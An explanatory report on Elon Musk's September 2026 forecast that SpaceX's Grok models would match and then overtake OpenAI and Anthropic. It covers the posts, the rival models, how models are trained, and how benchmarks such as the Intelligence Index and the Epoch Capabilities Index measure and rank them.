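# Elon Musk's September 2026 prediction that SpaceX would lead OpenAI and Anthropic in AI within six months

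## What did Musk predict, and in what setting?

On 24 September 2026, Elon Musk predicted that SpaceX would soon have an AI model as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies then leading the field. He said SpaceX could take the lead about three months after that. Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since early 2026, SpaceX has also owned the AI business that Musk founded as xAI and now calls SpaceXAI. That business makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them.

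Musk made the forecast in two posts on X, his social network. In the first, he gave SpaceX two to three months, or until about 24 December 2026. In the second, he gave it about six months, or until about 24 March 2027. As of 6 December 2026, neither date had passed.

### The two posts

In the first post, Musk wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months. Fable is a line of Anthropic models, and GPT-6 is OpenAI's current generation. *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), describes the exchange that followed. A user replied that SpaceXAI was finished because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better in two to three months. Musk answered that SpaceX would keep accelerating. He wrote that its AI effort was only three years old, compared with six years for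 Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that SpaceX would take the lead in about six months "if our second derivative remains strong".

Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) links to both posts. The ID numbers in those links encode the posting times, about 11:54 am and 12:32 pm in Washington. Musk therefore made the bolder forecast within forty minutes of the first post, in a retort to someone who had pointed out a flaw in it.

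"Cautiously optimistic" means Musk thinks the result is more likely than not, or at least hopes so, but he gives no probability. The six-month forecast isn't softened in this way. Both Forbes Italia and IT之家 report its main clause with a plain "will", and its only qualifications are the condition about the second derivative and the word "about".

If a model's ability is a quantity that rises over time, the first derivative is how fast it rises, and the second derivative, or acceleration, is how fast that speed changes. Musk was saying that Grok was improving faster and faster, and that SpaceX would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic if this continued. He used the word "remains," which presupposes that the acceleration was already strong in September.

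Some invented numbers make the claim easier to test. Suppose SpaceX is 12 points behind on some scale and both sides gain one point a month. If the rival holds that speed, SpaceX must add two thirds of a point per month to its own speed, every month, to draw level after six. By then it would be improving at five points a month, five times as fast as the company it was catching. In general the gap after *t* months is

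gap(*t*) = gap(0) − (*v*ₛ − *v*ᵣ)*t* − ½(*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ)*t*²

where *v* is the starting speed, *a* the acceleration, and the subscripts stand for SpaceX and the rival. Musk's condition covers only *a*ₛ. The user's objection was about the rival's terms, and on those Musk offered nothing beyond the relative youth of his own effort. If OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating just as hard, a strong second derivative at SpaceX would not close the gap at all.

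Musk had made the argument from youth before. In May 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis suggested on X that Musk should aim to control the best hardware instead of running the best AI model. Musk replied that he would never give up on making xAI the best, that it was half the age of Anthropic and a quarter the age of OpenAI, and that people should see where things stood in three years, according to IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'*. By the figures he gave in September, xAI was closer to a third of OpenAI's age. His September prediction also gave a much shorter timeframe, six months, though the two statements don't necessarily conflict, since the company could take the lead before the three years were up.

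Musk used the names "Fable" and "GPT-6" to indicate a class of model. IT之家 and Forbes Italia both give only those names, and he did not mention version 5.1. Fable 5.1 is still a reasonable reading of what he meant, because it was the current Fable when he posted.

In the same remarks, Musk added that intelligence far beyond what a job needs is pointless, and that nobody should put a brain like Newton's in a toaster. This view is in tension with his promise to take the lead. By that standard, a company might call itself the leader on speed or price while its best model trails. Musk also said that bringing huge amounts of computing hardware online quickly was very hard and that SpaceX was unusually good at it.

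### What the headlines left out

News outlets in several languages reported the posts within a day or two, often without the hedges. The Forbes Italia headline attributes to Musk, in quotation marks, the claim that SpaceX can get to the top of AI in six months. It omits his condition, though the article quotes both posts with their qualifications. On the Russian technology site iXBT, Jin (2026), in *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable*, announced that SpaceX was going to release an AI at the level of GPT-6 and Claude Fable in 2–3 months and lead the market in six. That headline drops both hedges and makes two further changes. Musk had written of having a model, which a company can do without releasing it, and he had said nothing about market share.

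The headline of a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026), says that Musk named the dates for such a model's arrival. The text is more careful, keeping both hedges and describing the timing as Musk's own forecast rather than a confirmed launch date, but it attributes the cautious optimism to the company instead of Musk. Of the four reports, only IT之家's has a headline that opens with the condition.

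### The dinner that evening

Hours after the posts, Musk went to dinner at the White House. Forbes Italia's article first says he made the forecast on the eve of important AI talks in Washington, in which he took part, and later calls the event a state dinner with President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. The page also links to an earlier piece that described the evening as a meeting between Trump and Xi about the future of AI.

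The setting was a state dinner that Trump and his wife, Melania, gave in the East Room for Xi and his wife, Peng Liyuan, during Xi's three-day visit to Washington (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass*, Associated Press). The White House guest list, which ABC News published in *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026), includes many people with no part in AI policy: the heads of Boeing, General Motors, ExxonMobil and Pfizer, several bank chiefs, three Supreme Court justices and three Fox News hosts.

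The guest list nonetheless included many technology executives. Among them were OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, as well as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Musk had a place at Trump's table, between Melania Trump and Su, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). He therefore spent the evening of his forecast in the same room as OpenAI's leaders, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not attend.

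It is mostly unknown what the guests said to each other about AI. The News International's subheadline claims that AI safety and the chip trade dominated the table talk, but the article quotes no such conversation. It reports that Altman and Zuckerberg chatted, and notes that they disagree in public. Altman wants shared industry standards, including agreed triggers for slowing down, while Zuckerberg thinks companies can regulate their own pace. The article also says Musk raised the idea of peer-reviewed testing of AI models between the United States and China, but doesn't say when. Weissert quotes from both toasts, and neither passage mentions AI. Trump spoke of different systems and lasting ties, then went off script to invite the guests to tour the construction site of his new ballroom.

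The two governments discussed AI during the day. The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026), a New York Times report, placed the dinner amid negotiations over tariffs, AI regulation and security. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi pressed for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. According to China's official summary of the meeting, which Stan (2026) described in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. Trump's resistance was consistent with his calls for faster development and his description of AI as a race against China.

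By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). They had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Super Intelligence Dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). None of this came out of the dinner, and the date is its only connection to Musk's posts in these accounts. Musk had also backed Amodei's warning that month about the need to slow AI down, and this makes the timing of his forecast more awkward than the guest list does.

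### The rivals and their models

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A day later, the model was reaching business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Musk chose the model as his benchmark three weeks after its release.

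OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had deployed, with its main gains in software engineering, operating computers and cybersecurity. It was also the first OpenAI model to reach what the company classes as "Critical" cyber ability (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The company did not officially describe Astra as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks, but Brockman said that in his personal view "we're there".

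Anthropic's models are all named Claude, followed by the name of a line (Opus, Fable or Mythos). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The Trump administration, worried by reports that suspected Chinese hackers had got into Mythos, soon imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to restrict access to both models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review. In July Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. Ten months earlier he had written that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Both remarks appear in *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), a Washington Examiner article that ChinaTechNews reposted.

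By September OpenAI disputed that ranking, saying that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Musk's phrase implies that Fable and GPT-6 are interchangeable, which OpenAI would have denied.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, a few months after signing a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. The company had twelve founding staff, including Musk, and most of them had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Fortune (2023). One of the twelve, Kyle Kosic, had come from OpenAI and said the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of companies would monopolise it. xAI's main product became the Grok chatbot, which is built into X and competes with ChatGPT and Claude in producing text, images and video.

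SpaceX merged with xAI early in 2026. It first sold shares to the public in June, and its AI business was renamed SpaceXAI in July, as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* recounts. That same month SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model since the listing. SpaceX also agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes software that helps programmers write code with AI. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), the purchase brought together computing power, SpaceX's own data and a fast-growing coding product in one company. After Trump ordered the switch to "super intelligence", Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, though Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, found no date for the change.

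Since SpaceX went public in June, Musk has been making his AI forecasts to public shareholders as well as private backers. AI absorbs most of the company's investment. SpaceX reported capital spending of $18.4 billion for the second quarter of 2026, nearly $16 billion of it on computing infrastructure for AI. Analysts had expected a total of $13.2 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that the shares fell by 6% to 8% in after-hours trading. An analyst at S&P Global blamed the AI portion, which was more than double expectations. Seven weeks later, Musk said on X that this spending could soon put SpaceX first in AI.

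The stock market prospectus had also disclosed that Anthropic, one of the two rivals Musk predicted SpaceX would overtake, is a major SpaceX customer. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to Colossus, the data centres in Memphis that xAI built to train Grok, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. Musk described the arrangement as short-term and wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". But the arrangement has grown, and in November 2026 Anthropic's filings showed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

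### How a model is made

Grok, Claude and GPT are all made through broadly the same process, and whether two to three months is realistic depends partly on how long its stages take.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase. Engineers collect an enormous body of text, computer code and other data and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves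 on to the next stretch of text.

Training on trillions of tokens, which typically takes tens of thousands of chips weeks or months, produces a base model. The model has learned grammar, facts and much of the structure of reasoning, but it only continues text. If asked a question, it may well respond with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

Developers usually then show the model some worked examples of good answers before starting reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often many times each, such as solving a math problem with a known answer, writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, or carrying out an errand using a web browser. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make whatever the model did in its successful attempts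 more likely. Nobody has to supply the solution, but the model has to succeed occasionally on its own for there to be any success to reinforce. This is one reason a stronger base model tends to gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

A developer can apply more reinforcement learning to a base model it already has and release the improved version within weeks. A larger base model needs a new pretraining run, which can occupy a big data centre for months before reinforcement learning starts. If SpaceX needed a new base model to reach the level of Fable or GPT-6, that model's pretraining had to be well under way or finished when Musk posted.

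## What would count as matching or leading OpenAI and Anthropic?

A company can finish training a model weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, and Musk's first post doesn't make clear which of the two events he was forecasting. Judging his prediction also requires deciding whether Grok has to match the models its rivals had in September or the ones they offer at the deadline, whether it has to lead overall or only on some kind of task, and whether a low price can make up for lower ability.

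### Having a model and releasing one

IT之家's Chinese translation adds "developed" in brackets after Musk's "have", which is the literal reading. On that reading, SpaceX could meet the December deadline with a model that only its own engineers had used, and nobody else could check whether it had met it.

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first with 60 points on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of AI model tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Customers could not use Fable 5 at the time. The best model available to them was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 56 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic therefore led OpenAI by five points if Fable 5 is counted, and by one point if only available models are.

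A test that anyone can apply has to require a release. Musk has ranked companies by what they release, as in his July praise of Anthropic in the Washington Examiner. Counting SpaceX's unreleased models would also mean counting the ones OpenAI and Anthropic keep internal, which outsiders can't rank. Requiring a release is a little stricter than Musk's wording, since a model that SpaceX finished in December and released in January would satisfy his post but fail the test.

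### September's models or the latest ones

The frontier moves quickly enough for this choice to decide the outcome. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leaders gain 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. OpenAI has already surpassed GPT-6 Astra, the model Musk named. Its GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index but still ranked behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A Grok model that equalled GPT-6 Astra on 24 December would match the September target but miss the November one by at least five points.

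Musk's wording suggests that the first deadline was for matching the models available in September. He named two that existed, much as he had said in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios. He also knew that newer models were coming, because in July he had written that Anthropic would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon". When challenged about the rivals' next models, he answered with the six-month forecast and didn't claim that SpaceX would match them within three months.

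At the second deadline, SpaceX has to be compared with the latest models, since overtaking a six-month-old model in March would not put it in the lead. Leads also tend to be short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, but that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. SpaceX could therefore take the lead in January and lose it before 24 March.

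### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis runs the models itself, under the same conditions, and takes a weighted average of their scores:

Index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₉*s*₉

Each *s* is a test score out of 100, and each *w* is that test's weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, with nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

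| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Office projects with thousands of source files | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated business apps | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
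| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complex computer jobs using typed commands | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research work using typed commands | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics problems | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Factual recall without invented answers | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert questions, half reasoning and half knowledge | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

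AA-Briefcase has no maximum score. It produces an Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess, based partly on comparisons of two models' work. According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Sonnet 5.5's 1812 becomes about 66 out of 100 and contributes almost ten points to the model's index score. The work is judged by AI models, and the panels that the firm lists contain models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but none from SpaceX. The firm uses three judges to limit favouritism towards a judge's own family of models, but any remaining favouritism would work against Grok.

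Tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight in version 5. If questions are public, a company can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then score well from memory. In early September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the private share to 40% "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had run out of room to improve. The private share then rose to 45% in version 4.3.

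Each revision of Artificial Analysis' main index changes the scale. Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on 1 September and 53 eight days later, with no change to the model. A revision can also change the order. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, which the firm announced on 4 September, but *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the two were level on 53 by 9 September. In between, the firm had added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, and it noted that Astra was stronger on both. Any comparison with Grok therefore has to use the same version for both models. If the main index changes again before a deadline, a fallback is the firm's newer Progress Index, which it designed to stay consistent over time.

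The Intelligence Index mainly measures performance on English text. It doesn't cover speech or image and video generation, which are a large part of what people use Grok for.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, including ones that other people ran, and not every model has taken every test. Its statistical method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and the expected score is

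score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With an invented steepness of 0.2, five more points of ability raise the score to 73%. If the model is already 20 points above the difficulty, the same five points raise its score only from 98% to 99%, so an easy benchmark does little to show which of two strong models is better. The software finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

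When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. If the relationship still held, Astra could complete tasks about a third longer than Fable 5.1 could. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

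Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones, so Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards. Companies can tune their models to popular benchmarks. A highly specialised model may score low despite excelling in its field. New data can slightly shift the scores of old models, so a fixed target such as "166" could go out of date. A model also needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, so a Grok released just before a deadline might not have one in time.

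### Rankings by votes

On sites such as WebDev Arena, a user makes a request, sees the work of two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is a model's rating. Artificial Analysis uses human graders in a similar way on AA-3D, a test of interactive 3D scenes that isn't part of its main index. In November GPT-6.2 Astra had 1318 there and Fable 5.2 had 1271. By the formula, graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. That is a modest edge, and it reverses the two models' order on the Intelligence Index.

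Votes measure whether people like a model's work, which fixed tests largely miss. They are a much weaker measure of whether the work is correct, because a voter may not notice a wrong figure in a well-written answer. Epoch leaves Elo-style rankings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Musk's prediction is about a level of ability, so first place in votes would only be supporting evidence.

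### Effort settings, set-ups and error

Many models let users choose how long the model works on a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the model 57 points at maximum effort, 52 at its default setting and 43 at the lowest. A Grok model that scored 53 at full effort would outscore Astra at the default setting most people use, but fall four points short of Astra's best score. SpaceX could truthfully publish only the first comparison.

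A model's score also depends on the software around it and on how testers handle its safety filters. In the tests behind the Intelligence Index, Astra completed 59% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it completed 56% when Artificial Analysis ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Anthropic's filters blocked a test question, testers could either mark it as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer it. Artificial Analysis let Opus answer, on roughly 8% of tasks.

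A small lead can also be due to chance. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so Astra's four-point lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to about three tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of lucky attempts but not the effect of which 70 tasks are in the test. For a model that passes 60%, the selection of tasks alone gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 70), or nearly six percentage points. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes part of this error. Epoch publishes 90% intervals with its scores, and these are often three to five points wide. OpenAI's o3 set a record with 147.1 in April 2025, but its interval overlapped with that of the previous leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

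### Who led in version 5?

At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57, but Opus led only three of the nine tests. Astra led two, and no Grok model led any. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder Full led one each, so six models from five companies could have claimed a lead in something.

The one-point margin also depends on the weights. Opus beat Astra by four points on FrontierCode and trailed it by eleven on CritPt. Shifting ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would move the comparison 1.5 points in Astra's favour, enough to put it first. The firm gave coding 25% and physics 10% based on its own judgement of what people use AI for.

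Some claims to the lead are still stronger than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 12 points behind Opus overall. If winning one test were enough, Moonshot would have been a leader in October alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Musk would have been predicting very little. SpaceX was close to that standard before he posted, since Grok 4.6 was within two points of first place on AutomationBench-AA in early September. His forecast wasn't limited to one kind of task, so it should be judged on overall ability.

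### Does the toaster argument change the standard?

Musk's toaster remark about wasted intelligence is right for many tasks. If two models both sort a customer's email correctly, the cheaper and faster one is better. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks.

In version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at a cost of $10.04 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. If we treat those scores, very roughly, as success rates, a customer who chose Opus would pay $877 more per hundred tasks and get three more successes, at about $290 each. That would be well worth paying to find a serious fault in a bank's software, but not to summarise a meeting.

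The argument fails where the best models still fall short of what the task needs. On FrontierCode the leading model scored 46%, and on GDP.pdf the best model met every requirement in only a third of its attempts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The argument also fails for long jobs made of easy steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% makes little difference on any single step but raises that figure to 90%.

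Musk has mixed ability and price before. *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026) reported in August that he had called that model "objectively #1" in intelligence, speed and cost. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it behind two Anthropic models on ability alone, though among the best for its price. But the September forecast can't be about value for money, because Fable is a poor benchmark for that. At $13.04 per task, Fable 5.1 was the most expensive of the ten highest-scoring models in version 5. The toaster argument is a good reason to buy a cheaper model, and perhaps a reason for SpaceX not to care about being first, but it doesn't change what being first means.

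### Two tests

Both tests below count only models that the public or paying customers can use, and compare each model at its highest effort setting on the same version of the index. The Intelligence Index comes first because Artificial Analysis publishes results quickly. It published scores for Grok 4.6 on the day of the release. The ECI serves as a check.

The threshold for a match is a judgement, but two points on the ECI is reasonable. Musk put Fable and GPT-6 in the same class when their ECI scores were two points apart, and a gap that small could easily be error.

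If SpaceX did not take the lead, Musk could say that his condition about acceleration had not been met, and nobody could prove him wrong because he gave no measure of acceleration. The second test therefore depends only on whether SpaceX took the lead.

- Matching test, 24 December 2026: SpaceX passes if it has released a Grok model by that date that scores no more than two points below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. On version 5 that means at least 55. If the index has no result for the model, it must be within two points of Astra's current score on the ECI. Test results may come later, but the release may not.
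- Leading test, 24 March 2027: SpaceX passes if, by that date, a released Grok model has ranked first on the Intelligence Index, ahead of every model then available from any other company. A tie is not a pass. If the ECI has another company's model ahead at the time, the lead is disputed. A lead that SpaceX takes early and then loses still counts, because Musk forecast that it would take the lead and did not say for how long.

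## How far behind was Grok when Musk spoke, and was the gap closing?

When Musk posted on 24 September 2026, SpaceX's best model was the three-day-old Grok 4.7. It scores 35 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks before the posts, Grok 4.6 had been only two points behind first place on the version of the index then in use. The gap grew because the new version has harder tests, which separate models that the older tests had scored alike, not because Grok got worse. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Grok fell further behind over the year to July 2026.

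### Three releases in eleven weeks

SpaceX started the summer far behind. Grok 4.3 came out at the end of April and scored four points higher than Grok 4.20 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) used at the time. On July's version, Grok 4.3 scored 38 and the leader scored 60.

Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July with 54 points, behind only Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a gain of 16 points over Grok 4.3 in ten weeks. Musk had disclosed that the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. On a test of factual recall, its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model invents an answer when it lacks the correct one, rose from 25% to 54%.

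SpaceX charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, when Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so Artificial Analysis measures cost per task separately. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 at $2.75 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. OpenAI had released Sol one day after Grok 4.5, and Sol scored five points higher.

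On 12 August Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with Sol and behind only Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62). Artificial Analysis reported a five-point gain over Grok 4.5, which means Grok 4.5's score had risen from 54 to 56 since July. Fable 5's score had also risen by two points, so the firm had probably adjusted the tests. SpaceX kept the price per token the same, but the cost per task rose to $0.84. The model did best on long jobs that involve using software tools. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that on 20 August Musk shared a post about the model's tie with Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's separate Agentic Index.

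SpaceX's deficit soon grew again, from two points to five, when Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, apparently on the same scale. Three days later, Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests and ranked SpaceXAI fourth among AI developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, with a larger base model and the same token prices.

### SpaceX's own results

SpaceX published its own benchmark results with each release. Its chart for Grok 4.5 showed the model beating Opus 4.8 on several tests, though Axios noted that the company did not claim to beat its rivals' largest and latest models. The company reported that Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 on every test it listed (Hall, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026) and beat Fable 5 on three of nine tests (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

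For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gave these figures:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office projects, Elo) | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
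| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer jobs) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 scored higher than Grok 4.6 on every test and nearly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench. It beat Fable 5.1 on three tests and lost on four. In the OpenAI column, SpaceX compared Grok with the older Sol, although GPT-6 Astra had been out for eighteen days. Astra does appear in a separate chart of GDPval, a test built from the work of professionals such as lawyers and nurses, where it came last of four models. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already found that Astra did worse than Sol on its own version of GDPval, although Astra was the stronger model overall. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that SpaceX also tested Astra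 on EEBench, where it scored higher than Grok 4.7.

SpaceX also chose some comparisons that favoured Grok. One used CursorBench, a benchmark developed by Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed in June to buy. Grok 4.7 averaged $4.69 per task on it, less than Sol or Fable 5.1, but as Deutscher points out, SpaceX ran both rivals at settings that put quality ahead of cost. SpaceX seems to have reported scores honestly where an outsider measured the same thing. Artificial Analysis measured Sol at 40% and Fable 5.1 at 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so SpaceX's figure for Fable was, if anything, too high.

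### The same models on harder tests

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*, an overview of the company's models, gives scores for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 on version 5.0.1, a minor update of version 5. The table compares each Grok score with the best rival's score on the same scale and excludes models released after Musk's posts.

| Grok model and index version | Grok's score | Best rival | Gap | Grok's cost per task |
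|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, July version | 54 | Fable 5, 60 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Grok 4.6, August version | 61 | Opus 5, 63 | 2 | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6, version 5 | 31 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 26 | $4.68 |
| Grok 4.7, version 5 | 35 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | 22 | $7.77 |

Adding Fable 5.1 would not change the last two rows. Artificial Analysis did not give Fable 5.1's overall score when it announced version 5, but the third-place model scored 55, so Fable 5.1 scored 55 at most.

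The change of index affected Grok's measured gap more than any model release did. On 3 September, the day before it changed the index, Artificial Analysis described Astra's performance as similar to Sol's, which Grok 4.6 had matched three weeks earlier. Grok 4.6 was therefore roughly level with Astra on the old index, but it is 26 points behind on version 5.

One explanation is that Terminal-Bench 2.1 was too easy to show a large difference in ability between Grok 4.6 and Astra. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on that version, in line with the leading models. On version 4.0, which has harder tasks, SpaceX reported a score of 20.3% for Grok 4.6, while Artificial Analysis measured 59% for Astra.

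Version 5 also relies more on private questions, so a developer that had tuned its models to the public ones would lose ground. There is little evidence that Grok's developer had done this. Grok 4.6 did about as well as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which was always private. Other trailing models also fell further behind. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12 when version 5 was introduced.

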